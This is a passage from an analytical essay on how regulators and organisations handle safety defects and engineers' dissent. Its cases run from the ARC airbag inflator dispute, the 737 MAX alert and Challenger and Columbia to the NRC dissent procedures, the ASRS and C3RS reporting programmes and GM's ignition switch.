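ARC also relied on tests in which its engineers fired 918 older inflators from salvage yards, 459 of each of two designs, and none ruptured. NHTSA's statisticians had suggested testing 459 of each design because, if one inflator in 100 would rupture, the chance of seeing no ruptures in 459 tests would be 0.99 to the power of 459, or about 1%. The tests therefore gave good evidence that the rupture rate in those designs was below one in 100.

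But nobody claimed a rate anywhere near that high. ARC cited three more test programmes, which bring the total to about 3,000 inflators without a rupture. At NHTSA's estimated rate, the chance of at least one rupture in 3,000 firings is less than 2%. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take nearly 580,000 firings without a rupture. The tests were therefore almost as consistent with NHTSA's view as with ARC's view that the ruptures were isolated.

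The parties also disagreed about causes. ARC argued that nobody had found one cause common to all seven ruptures, and that two of them had nothing to do with weld flash. NHTSA replied that some inflators had blocked openings and others had weak welds, and that both faults came from the same welding process. It described the defect broadly enough to cover both. US courts have allowed NHTSA to establish a defect from a part's record of failures alone, though engineers might want a more precise explanation.

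The leading case, a 1975 dispute over GM wheels, requires a "significant" number of failures to show a defect, which means only more than a trivial number. ARC pointed out that the court in that case considered as many as 1,503 failure claims from 200,000 vehicles, a far higher rate than its own product's. NHTSA relied on a 1977 ruling about engine fires, in which the court held that even a very small number of expected accidents can be too many if the danger is severe. When ARC complained that the agency was asking it to "prove a negative", NHTSA cited another ruling that made manufacturers responsible for gathering data on causes.

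Some of NHTSA's other evidence was stronger than the rest. It found only one comparable US rupture among other makers' front airbag inflators, after excluding Takata inflators already under recall, probable counterfeits and a case with signs of tampering. It also found a 2020 patent application in which ARC described some existing inflator designs as "potentially hazardous for vehicle occupants". The 195,166 rejected inflators are harder to interpret. Seven of the salvaged inflators contained debris near the opening and all seven fired normally, so a rejected inflator would not necessarily have ruptured.

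ARC also argued that NHTSA could not legally make it recall the inflators even if they were defective. The recall provisions of the Safety Act cover makers of vehicles and replacement parts, and ARC made original parts. It accepted that a supplier might have to notify NHTSA of a defect, but argued that car makers were responsible for deciding whether there was one, since they had the complaints, warranty claims and vehicle records.

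ARC had a point about who carries out recalls, since NHTSA's 2024 notice also made car makers generally responsible for them. But the rule on parts used by several car makers also requires the supplier to report. Under ARC's reading, a supplier could avoid reporting by never deciding whether its part was defective, while car makers could say they were waiting for the supplier or for NHTSA.

### Still no order against ARC

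NHTSA paused the process in December 2024. After considering the comments, it wanted more information from ARC, the module makers and the car makers before deciding whether to continue, according to Fortune's *US hits pause massive recall nearly 50 million automobile air bag inflators* (2024). Carrier Management (2024) reported that the agency was looking for engineering differences between inflators in different vehicles and for differences between factories and production lines. Manufacturers had already cited such differences in asking NHTSA to exclude some groups of inflators, and the agency had rejected their requests only four months earlier.

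NHTSA had still not ordered an ARC recall by late April 2026. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades* describes an order of 29 April 2026 about a different inflator, marked DTN60DB. Individual recalls of ARC parts have continued. ClubAlfa's *The unintended "explosive" legacy of the Hyundai Elantra* describes one for some Elantras built in 2015, because of low propellant density rather than weld flash. Hyundai had not confirmed any ruptures in those cars.

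The DTN60DB case moved much faster. NHTSA (2026) published its initial decision on 6 April, after 12 ruptures had killed ten people and severely injured two. It allowed comments until 17 April and issued the final decision 12 days later. According to NHTSA's *Final decision air bag inflator marked DTN60DB*, unknown importers had brought the inflators into the country, probably illegally, and the company whose name was on them suggested they might be counterfeit.

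So the procedure can take weeks. But ARC's case involved far fewer deaths, at least a dozen car makers facing the cost of a recall, and a supplier prepared to contest every step. The public process helped outsiders understand and judge the arguments, but it did not settle the dispute between ARC and NHTSA, and millions of drivers may still have the inflators.

### The missing alert on the 737 MAX

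Aircraft manufacturers have less time to report than car makers, but more control over when that time starts. Under section 21.3 of Title 14, the holder of an aircraft's type certificate (the FAA's approval of its design) must report a defect that it determines has caused, or could cause, one of a list of occurrences, including fires, engine failures and flight-control faults that interfere with normal control. The company must report within 24 hours of determining this.

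The FAA also delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers. Under an organisation designation authorisation, some of a company's employees check and approve designs on the agency's behalf. The FAA benefits from their detailed knowledge, but their employer has a commercial interest in the result.

Boeing's handling of the "AOA Disagree" alert, which warns 737 MAX pilots that sensors conflict, shows that a 24-hour reporting deadline has little effect if the company finds no hazard. Boeing required the alert on every 737 MAX, but the display software from its supplier, Rockwell Collins, did not meet that requirement. Boeing found the mistake within months of delivering the first aircraft. Its specialists judged the mistake harmless and decided that a fix could wait for the next planned software update.

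According to Boeing's 2019 statement, senior leaders took no part in that review and learned of the problem only after the Lion Air crash of 29 October 2018. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November saying that the alert was available only with the optional indicator. It told the FAA about the problem the same month. Before the bulletin, an airline without the indicator could reasonably have believed that the alert worked.

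The FAA later rated the missing alert as low risk, so it largely agreed with Boeing's engineers. But it said telling airlines earlier would have helped avoid confusion. Section 21.3 probably did not require Boeing to report the missing alert, because a missing warning message does not clearly fit the section's list of reportable occurrences and Boeing had determined there was no hazard. This makes the alert a harder case than the GM switch.

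Congress tightened the rules on disclosure and delegation in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Companies that hold or seek a type certificate for a large passenger aircraft must now give the FAA safety-critical information about it, even if the agency has delegated the related work. The Act also made it unlawful for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with employees doing delegated work, for example by threatening or berating them. Neither the company nor the FAA may stop those employees from contacting the agency directly.

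The disclosure duty might still miss a fault like the one in the AOA Disagree alert. The Act's definition of safety-critical information covers systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command, such as the software that pushed the nose down in both 737 MAX crashes. It also covers failures that the company expects to be hazardous or catastrophic. A failure that the company sincerely considers minor may fit neither description. The protections for employees could help more, but only if an engineer doubted the company's assessment and was willing to take the question to the FAA.

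### Device makers must write down why they did not report

eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals* requires a manufacturer or importer to tell the FDA within ten working days of starting to fix or withdraw a medical device, if it is doing so to reduce a risk to health or to remedy a breach of the law that may present such a risk. The deadline runs from the start of that work, which an outsider can establish more easily than when the company decided to act.

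Suppose a company changes the software in an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient's vein. One of its engineers thinks the old version could deliver too much of a drug, but the company classes the change as a routine improvement. Under the rules in the eCFR, companies don't have to report actions that only improve a device's performance or quality, so the FDA receives no report.

The company must still keep a record of the change under section 806.20 of Title 21. The record has to describe the events that led to the change and justify the decision not to report it. A designated person must review and evaluate that justification. The company has to keep the record for two years beyond the device's expected life, even if it stops making the device, and pass it on to any new manufacturer. If the pumps have a long enough expected life, someone who suspects in ten years that they were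 dangerous can therefore look up why the company thought otherwise.

FDA officials can inspect and copy these records. FDA's *Corrections & Removals*, part of its guidance for inspectors, directs them to sample the files on unreported actions and check that they contain the required information. If inspectors find an apparent serious recall that the company did not report, they are to discuss it with the company, so a disagreement can begin without a death, a complaint or a dissenting engineer. Inspectors may list an unresolved discrepancy in the formal observations they leave at the end of the inspection.

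Device makers have reasons to treat a problem as not reportable. Reports are open to the public, and MD+DI's *Corrections and removals* warns that competitors may use them to discredit a firm or its products. The FDA removes trade secrets before releasing a report. It also added a provision to the rule that lets a company state that its report is not an admission that the device caused a death or serious injury (FDA, 1997).

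A similar provision might have helped in the ARC dispute. ARC objected that NHTSA's demand would force it to declare its inflators defective. A form that let a supplier report the ruptures, name its customers and deny the defect would have made it easier for ARC to cooperate. It would not have settled who should pay to replace 51 million inflators, which was probably the larger obstacle.

### What exposes a contested judgement best

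The device rule is the best of these designs for finding a judgement that nobody outside the company knows about. NHTSA's process makes far more evidence and argument public, but the agency first has to suspect a defect, and in ARC's case it needed special orders to collect much of the evidence. Section 21.3 gives the FAA little to examine if a manufacturer decides there is no hazard.

This requires device companies to document every correction, including trivial ones. The FDA has to send inspectors who understand the product well enough to recognise a weak justification, and because they read only a sample, a bad decision can go unnoticed for years. Companies may also write guarded justifications if they expect an official or a court to read them. These drawbacks still seem modest compared with those of the ARC investigation, which began in 2015 and had not produced a recall order more than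 ten years later.

The device rule has a serious gap, though. It requires a record only when a company corrects or removes a device, so a company that finds a flaw and leaves the device alone doesn't have to keep one under section 806.20. A similar rule for aircraft would have required no record of the 737 MAX defect in 2017, because Boeing had put off the fix. Part 21 is better here because it requires nuclear firms to keep their evaluations even if they find no defect and change nothing.

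A stronger rule would combine the two. A company would have to record its reasons whenever it judged a known deviation harmless, have a named person review them, and keep them for the life of the product. For products with many deviations, the company could keep full records only for deviations in safety functions and short entries for the rest. Even then, an inspector would see only the company's side. Section 806.20 requires a reviewed justification, but not the objections of an engineer who disagreed with it.

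## How do safety agencies record and decide engineers' dissent?

A device maker can document why it judged a flaw harmless without recording that one of its engineers disagreed. NASA and the NRC have procedures meant to bring such disagreement to whoever makes the decision. NASA wrote its current procedure after losing two space shuttles. In both cases, engineers had raised the problem that later destroyed the shuttle, but the most senior decision-makers never heard their full case.

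### The night before Challenger

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints between them with rubber O-rings. On the evening of 27 January 1986, its engineers advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning, because cold O-rings might not seal properly. The forecast was well below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C), the lowest temperature at any earlier launch, and Thiokol recommended in writing that NASA wait until it was at least that warm. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had already warned about the joint in a memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces. He asked the company to put a team on the problem at once and said he feared "losing a flight along with all the launch pad facilities" if it did not.

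The engineers could not prove that a colder launch would fail. During a conference call of about two hours, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, argued for launching. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, that NASA then asked for a reassessment and more data. He said Thiokol asked for about five minutes off the line, took about half an hour, and came back to report that the effect of temperature was "inconclusive" and recommend a launch. Thiokol's managers had reversed the company's advice while their engineers still opposed launching.

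Inconclusive test results justify a launch only if engineers have to prove that launching is unsafe. If Thiokol had been required to prove that the seals would work in the cold, Challenger would not have launched on the same data.

One of Marshall's two senior managers at the site testified that Marshall had examined the data thoroughly and that everyone had been able to give their view. That may be true of the call, but the officials who made the final launch decision were not on it. The Rogers Commission found that these officials did not know about the recent O-ring problems, Thiokol's original written advice, or the engineers' continuing opposition. They also did not clearly understand a separate warning from Rockwell, which built the orbiter, about ice on the launch pad. The Commission concluded that they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. Challenger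 broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people aboard died.

### Three requests for pictures of Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of foam up to 27 inches long broke off Columbia's fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch. It hit the underside of the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour, near the heat-resistant panels on the front edge, according to a case study by NASA (2011).

Columbia's launch films showed the strike but not the damage, so engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit. Bob Page, who chaired the group studying the films, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, about getting them. Hale, who had a top secret clearance and knew how to request images from the military, agreed to look into it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's account, carried by Spaceflight Now, this was the first of three separate requests. The Board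 also counted at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage.

NASA never got the pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, ended the effort to get them after finding nobody who would state a formal requirement for them. The engineers assessing the strike had to rely on a computer model meant for much smaller debris. Senior managers then heard that the foam posed no threat to a safe return, but they heard little about how uncertain that conclusion was. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard.

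Thiokol's engineers openly opposed a launch, whereas Columbia's engineers were asking for information. A manager can turn down a request for pictures without noticing that this is a safety decision, and then nobody more senior will know there is anything to review.

NASA's safety staff might have stepped in, but they "frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support", according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident’s Organizational Causes* (2003).

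### NASA's technical authorities and formal dissent

The Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority to control technical requirements and decide on every waiver of them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that the agency adopted the idea in NPR 7120.5, its rules for managing space flight programmes, and applied it to all those programmes, not only the shuttle. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. NASA (2013) traces both this arrangement and the agency's protection of dissenting opinions to the Board's report.

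NASA's technical authorities, who are outside the project's chain of command, have a say in whether a project can waive a technical requirement. Boeing's delegated engineers are less independent, because they work for the company that wants the approval. But the technical authorities are still NASA employees, and the agency as a whole wants its missions to fly.

NASA tries to reserve formal dissent for serious matters. Its older training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, list "The other alternative is better" among remarks that don't qualify. An objection from an engineer who would have chosen differently but can live with the decision doesn't qualify either. Dissent need not be about safety, though. Under NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, a dissenter must believe that a decision should change "for the good of NASA", which also covers mission success.

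NASA's technical authorities guide a dissent through the system, according to *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023). The two sides' joint statement goes up one level, but the dispute must be reported at least two levels above the original decision, according to a NASA presentation on the procedure. In urgent cases, the two sides can present their arguments orally and write them up afterwards.

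These rules deal quite directly with what went wrong in 1986. Notifying managers two levels up would probably have taken the objection past Marshall's booster managers to the people who approved the launch. The joint statement would have made it harder to pass on only the word "inconclusive", because the engineers would have helped to write it. But Thiokol's engineers had first lost the argument to their own managers, and a NASA procedure does little for a supplier's employee unless someone at NASA takes up the objection. The rules would have helped less with Columbia, where someone would first have had to recognise that refusing the pictures was a decision worth disputing.

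NASA's slides refer to "numerous examples" of dissents that led to improvements. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show what share of dissents succeed.

### How the NRC handles dissent before and after a decision

NRC staff can file a non-concurrence while a document is still in draft. *Fission Stories #194*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, describes how this works for a routine inspection report. Ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed the draft, some more than once, and a block on the document recorded their 13 approvals. If one of them had still disagreed after discussion, the block would have shown that person's name with a non-concurrence. The objector would also have filled out a form, which the agency would have had to answer in writing.

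The objection can then go with the document to the people who have to approve it. When NRC staff asked the commissioners to approve changes to reactor inspections, they disclosed in the same paper that someone had filed a non-concurrence about how inspectors decide whether a finding is more than minor. The commissioners could therefore see before they voted that the staff were divided, whereas NASA's launch officials had lacked that information.

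A differing professional opinion comes after the agency has settled on a position. A contractor can ask for extra funding to prepare one. Under the NRC's 2023 directive, an office director, a regional administrator or one of their deputies decides the case. That official helps choose a panel of employees who know the subject and reads its report before deciding. The submitter gets the reasons for the decision, and any follow-up work has a completion date.

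A submitter who disagrees with the outcome can appeal to the executive director for operations, the NRC's most senior staff official. If the office involved reports directly to the commissioners, the appeal goes to them instead. The first decision-maker provides a statement of views on the points still in dispute.

The panel has at least three members, and the submitter can nominate one of them. The other members can be persuaded, as the Columbia Generating Station case below shows, so the Union of Concerned Scientists is too pessimistic when it complains that this arrangement keeps the submitter's sympathisers in a minority. A better complaint is that the panel only advises, and the official who decides may also run the office whose work is in dispute. In 2008, for instance, a submitter challenged how NRC staff were closing a long-running reactor safety issue. The three panel members were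 appointed by the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which regulates operating reactors (Leeds, 2008, *Ad Hoc Review Panel*).

### Two published cases

In one case, NRC staff filed differing professional opinions against the agency's approval of requests from a nuclear plant's owner. The panel reviewing the opinions issued its report on 5 June 2017. The director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation decided on 28 June, and the NRC published the opinions, the report and the decision on 21 July.

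These dates come from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*. Its full title includes the phrase "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong", which plainly reflects the group's view that the dissenters had won much of the argument but still lost the decision. Whether or not that view is fair to the director, outsiders could compare his reasons with the panel's because all the documents were public. Under Part 21, the public cannot make a similar comparison when a supplier finds that a deviation is harmless.

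The second case shows more of what a panel examines. The NRC had issued a "white" finding, the second-lowest of its four levels of seriousness, over the packaging and shipping of radioactive waste at the Columbia Generating Station, a reactor in Washington State. The plant blamed its own management for failing to ensure proper decisions and oversight. NRC staff then wrote a report that accepted the plant's review of how far the problem extended.

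A staff member objected to that report, arguing in part that nobody could tell whether the plant or the NRC had properly checked how far the cause extended. That concern was sensible, because weak management could easily have affected work other than waste shipments.

The panel, made up of NRC employees, also wrote that it "could not understand the rationale" for the agency's decision to accept the plant's review of whether similar problems existed elsewhere. It ruled the objection to that decision substantiated, according to NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018).

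Outsiders see only the cases whose submitters choose to make the final file public, and managers review those records before release. The published cases may differ from the rest, perhaps because people who feel vindicated or badly treated are more eager to publish.

An NRC poster charts the number of filings by year up to 2019, but neither agency appears to publish how often filings changed a decision. This is a serious gap, because if nearly all dissents failed, it would be important to know whether the dissenters were usually wrong or managers rarely listened.

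### The 2018 study of reprisal

The NRC also studied whether fear was keeping people from using these procedures. Its Office of Enforcement began the study after worrying results from staff surveys in 2015. The office combined those surveys with later ones and questioned people who had filed dissents. It also asked the Inspector General, the staff union and the personnel, legal and civil rights offices how many reports of reprisal they had received. A group from several offices and the union suggested remedies.

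The study defined reprisal to include harassment by colleagues as well as retaliation by an employer. It did not evaluate the dissent procedures. NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains the study's text, with some results blacked out.

| Staff who agreed that | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up at the NRC | 45% (1998) | 77% (2015) |
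| People can take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% (2015) |
| Management actively tries to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% (2015) |
| They can raise concerns or different opinions without fear of negative consequences | 65% (2016) | 69% (2017) |

The first two rows show large improvements, but neither figure had changed significantly since 2009. The drop in the third row is harder to interpret, because 36% of staff in 2015 said they did not know.

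In answers more directly about formal dissent, about a third of staff thought that using the procedures harmed a person's career, and about half didn't know. About 62% would be willing to use them and about 15% would not. Of those unwilling, 82% cited fear of negative consequences, or roughly one in eight of all employees. One in five had heard of someone in the past year who met a negative reaction after raising a differing view.

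Yet the offices and the union could identify only about five reports of reprisal in three years. The NRC kept no central count, so the same complaint could appear twice and others could be missing. The study suggested that people might not report reprisal because they expected to be disbelieved, ignored or punished further. A complaint could also end up with the managers it was about. The low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that reprisal was rare.

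The evidence that reprisal was common is weak too. A 2010 Inspector General audit found several people whose performance ratings fell right after they filed a non-concurrence, but could not establish that the filing caused the drop. Many of the dissenters who answered the Office of Enforcement's surveys believed they had suffered some negative consequence. The NRC blacked out the detailed results, arguing that readers might identify the few respondents.

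Lochbaum, the nuclear engineer who had requested the study, obtained an unredacted page from a confidential source. In *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), he worked out that nine people who had filed differing professional opinions had probably answered the 2013 survey. In the 2016 survey, 100% of respondents reported a negative consequence, but he acknowledged that there may have been only one respondent.

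According to the study, the data did not conclusively show widespread reprisal or a "chilled work environment", the NRC's term for a workplace where several people think that speaking up is discouraged or punished. Lochbaum argued that the NRC did have one by its own definition. His argument is stronger, since the definition depends on what people perceive, which the surveys measured. The NRC's treatment of the companies it regulates also supports him. When 20% or more of a plant's workers feared retaliation for raising concerns, the NRC had historically treated this as a possible matter for the plant's management to address. The study found that about 20% of the NRC's own staff thought speaking up could lead to reprisal.

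The group's suggestions included a formal policy against reprisal for raising safety concerns, though several members thought this unnecessary. The NRC's 2023 directive refers to a policy for handling allegations of reprisal. It also commits the Inspector General to make reasonable efforts to supply counts of allegations and investigations on request, which should make the next study easier.

### Does dissent delay decisions and reward obstinacy?

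Managers may feel that formal dissent lets one stubborn person hold up everyone else's work. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, made a milder version of this argument in March 2026, when he told Nuclear News that the agency had been slow to resolve differing views and that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a pro-nuclear group, had already called for faster reviews, more ways to settle disputes without escalation, and effort in proportion to the risk in its *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025). The ADVANCE Act, a law partly intended to speed up nuclear licensing, also required the NRC to keep a dissent's effect on its schedules in proportion to the safety issue.

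The NRC responded in March 2026 by cutting its time limits sharply.

| Procedure | Before March 2026 | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 business days in practice | 11 to 15 business days |
| Differing professional opinion | Goal of 135 business days, which the NRC sometimes missed | 11 to 21 business days |

Under the old goals, a review of a differing professional opinion could take 27 weeks, and an appeal could add 77 business days, or about 15 weeks. The review goal had been shorter in the NRC (2004) edition of the directive, which set a time frame of 120 days.

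A long review doesn't necessarily delay the original decision, though. A non-concurrence can delay a document because nobody has signed it yet. A differing professional opinion challenges a position the agency has already adopted, so the agency can usually proceed while the panel works. In the 2017 case, the plant's owner already had its approval. The dissenters arguably had more reason than the owner to complain about the wait, because if they were right, a bad decision stayed in force for longer.

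Much of the delay also seems to have come from the NRC having employees review dissents on top of their normal jobs. Under the new system they work on a dissent full time, and the agency first checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue. Two trial non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 business days, about 87% less than the old figure. That is promising, but two cases are weak evidence of whether reviewers will catch as many mistakes when working faster, and neither was a differing professional opinion. In 2017 the director took 17 business days to decide after receiving the panel's report. At that pace, only four of the new 21 business days would remain for all the earlier steps.

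There is less evidence that dissenters are obstinate. Staff file only about ten dissents a year, and many expect doing so to hurt their careers. NASA screens out stubbornness by requiring a sound rationale. The NRC's panel on the Columbia Generating Station found merit in at least part of one dissent. Some dissenters are surely just stubborn, but nobody can tell how many without figures on outcomes.

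The new screening tool could cause more trouble than the shorter deadlines. It ranks each dissent by safety significance, and higher-ranked dissents get more resources. This makes sense when everyone agrees on how serious an issue is, but engineers often dissent because they think their managers have underrated it. In 1986, a screener who shared the Marshall managers' view of the O-rings could have ranked the Thiokol engineers' objection as minor. Dissenters should at least be able to challenge the ranking before it limits the review.

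NASA renamed the "dissenting opinion" a "formal dissent" and updated the process in August 2020, then clarified parts of its technical authority rules in December 2023 (NASA, 2023). The listed changes end in 2023, so they don't show whether NASA changed anything in 2025 or 2026.

A written dissent can also be useful to people outside the agency long after the decision because, unlike an objection made only in a meeting, it leaves a document they can request. On 18 September 2026, two senior Democrats in Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, wrote to the NRC's chairman about the agency's rewriting of 47 regulations under Executive Order 14300. They requested every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about those changes, along with management's response to each, and gave the agency 15 days to answer (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

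## Why do people report problems or stay silent?

A dissent procedure helps only if people will use it. In the NRC's 2018 study of reprisal, most of the staff who would not use the agency's procedures cited fear of the consequences. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) found that 34 of the 40 employees interviewed had at some point felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. Some feared being labelled a troublemaker or damaging a relationship, and others thought speaking up would change nothing.

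*Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (Detert and Burris, 2007) studied 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. Employees who saw their manager as open to ideas spoke up more, apparently because they felt safer doing so. The study looked at suggestions for improvement, which are less risky to raise than safety defects. Speaking up could also be the cause, since managers may seem more open to people who already talk to them.

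### How NASA came to collect pilots' mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles Airport, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots elsewhere, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

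The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to use reports against the people who sent them. Many in aviation still had misgivings about confessing to the agency that could punish them, as Reynard's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* (1992) explains. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to redesign and run the programme. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

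In one report in NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), a private pilot flying up the California coast called air traffic control at least four times without an answer. The pilot descended to pass under the controlled airspace around Monterey, turned to stay near the shore, and strayed into the core of that airspace for about a minute. The pilot admitted a loss of awareness, but also described years of poor radio reception and suggested putting a transceiver on a nearby ridge. An inspector who found the violation from the aircraft's track alone would not have learned about the radio problem.

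Each report form has a strip with the reporter's name on it. Two analysts screen the report within five working days, and one may call the reporter with questions. NASA then removes the identifying details, returns the time-stamped strip to the reporter as proof of filing, and eventually destroys the original report, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the legal protection. The FAA will not ask NASA who sent a report and will not use it in enforcement. If the agency learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend his or her certificate if:

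- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years; and
- the person can prove that he or she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she knew or should have known about it.

NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

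### What 12,000 reports a month can't show

NASA received 11,992 reports in June 2026, nearly half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, up 36% from 8,846 in February. February is a short month, people may fly more in summer, and some groups may have become more willing to report, so the increase does not mean that flying became 36% more dangerous. Similarly, reports fell 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet.

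The number of reports can't serve as an accident rate because the system excludes accidents. Several people can also report the same event, and NASA does not verify what they write. *ASRS*, NASA's published case for the system, warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of events. Nobody knows what share of events people report, so the reports can't show how often events happen. The public database is even more selective, because fewer than 20% of reports enter it, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

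Smaller programmes have the same problem. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows monthly reports from its members falling from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggested that flying had become safer or that the season was quieter, but acknowledged that people might also be reporting less.

Individual reports are more useful than the totals. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts about reported hazards. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X. But NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard. The 2026 newsletter with the Monterey report also included an air traffic controller's plea about an approach to Teterboro, New Jersey, where a jet and another aircraft had been on a collision course. Controllers had complained about that approach for years.

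### Four railroads and their derailments

NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) tried to measure the effect of a similar programme, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), in which "close calls" include near misses and unsafe conditions. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) covers five years of the programme at each of four sites, run by Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak.

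Workers sent reports to an outside body, either NASA or the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which removed the names. A team of union members, managers and FRA inspectors then looked for causes and recommended fixes to the railroad. Workers who reported got some protection from discipline, on terms set in each railroad's agreement.

| Site | What the evaluators compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
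| 1 | Derailments from human error per 100,000 cars moved, before and after the fixes began | Down 41%, from 4.85 to 2.87. A comparison site at the same railroad showed no significant change. |
| 2 | Monthly derailments caused by damaged switches, in months of low and high use of C3RS | 30% lower in high-use months, at 0.56 against 0.80 |
| 3 | Monthly derailments in the yard, before and after C3RS began | Down 20%, which was not statistically significant. There was no comparison site. |
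| 4 | Yearly derailments, before and after the fixes began | Down 32%, but areas without C3RS improved by 40%. |

Site 1 provides the best evidence, because its comparison site had a similar volume of trains and the same senior manager. But Site 1 started with more than twice the comparison site's derailment rate and still had a higher rate at the end. Some of the improvement may just have been an unusually bad yard returning to normal.

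At Site 2, the evaluators counted a month as high use if workers reported at least one "run-through" switch, a switch damaged by a train passing through it when it was set the wrong way. Most of the low-use months came before C3RS existed, so this was largely a before-and-after comparison without a control group. Snowfall was heavier in the C3RS years, and adjusting for it brought the reduction close to 50%. Injuries were also 18% lower when the railroad was busy carrying out relevant fixes.

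Disciplinary hearings fell by 39% at Site 3, which had another safety programme running at the same time. The fall is weak evidence of improved safety, since a programme that protects reporters from discipline should reduce hearings even if nobody works more carefully. For much the same reason, the evaluators had decided not to measure speeding by the number of engineers who lost their certification. They found no reliable alternative, although workers reported speeding more than anything else.

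The FRA did not assign railroads to the programme at random. The evaluators also used different measures at different sites, partly based on what workers had reported and said in interviews, which makes it easier to find an improvement somewhere. The results make it plausible that C3RS prevented derailments, but I wouldn't expect another railroad to get a 41% reduction.

Site 4 had over three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site. Many of the reports lacked useful detail, and Ranney and colleagues describe a "get out of jail free" attitude among workers. Management had also introduced harsher discipline, and one worker lost six months' work over an offence related to his report. The share of workers willing to report fell from 82% to 62% at Site 4, while at Sites 1 and 2 it rose from about half to 83%. When asked why they wouldn't report, 55% at Site 4 said it was too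 much bother, 29% feared punishment and 23% thought nothing would change.

Both freight railroads eventually left the programme, while the two passenger railroads stayed. In March 2023, all the large freight railroads committed to joining, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a pilot at one of them. Workers at the three terminals in the pilot doubted that the railroad would keep their reports confidential or protect them from discipline. Their caution was understandable, because the railroad had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year and had scheduled this one for 12 months. The evaluation did not measure any effect on accidents.

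### How GM staff learned to avoid the word "defect"

GM's engineers had less to fear from a regulator than a pilot does, because the defective ignition switch didn't mean they had personally broken a rule. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor who investigated the switch for GM's board, reported in 2014 on why the company still took so long to act. By 2004, engineers knew that a Cobalt could lose power if the driver's knee knocked the key. They classed this as a customer convenience issue because the driver could still steer and brake, though with more effort. They did not realise that losing power also disabled the airbags.

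This classification made the problem less urgent and let GM treat cost as a reason not to fix it. GM closed an internal inquiry in 2005 without fixing the switch, partly because no proposed solution had an acceptable business case. The problem then passed between committees and groups. Witnesses told Valukas that they had raised it and proposed solutions that never got past a committee, but he struggled to find out who had decided anything. Employees called this the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed at each other.

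In a 2008 training presentation, GM also told staff to avoid words such as "defect" and suggested "does not perform to design" instead. It suggested replacing "problem" with "issue", "condition" or "matter". Some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. The man who drafted a 2005 bulletin to dealers about the switch said GM generally left the word "stall" out of such bulletins because it might suggest the cars needed a recall. He was also reluctant to push hard on safety because he thought GM had forced out his predecessor for doing so.

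There is a reasonable case for some of this. People who sue a company can demand its internal documents, and a memo that calls a part defective can be very damaging even if the writer was only guessing. For the brake valve in the first section, "closes in 70 milliseconds instead of 50" is more useful than "death trap". But an engineer who thinks the valve could kill someone also needs to write that down. Otherwise the next engineer will see a departure from the specification and not know that anyone thought it was dangerous.

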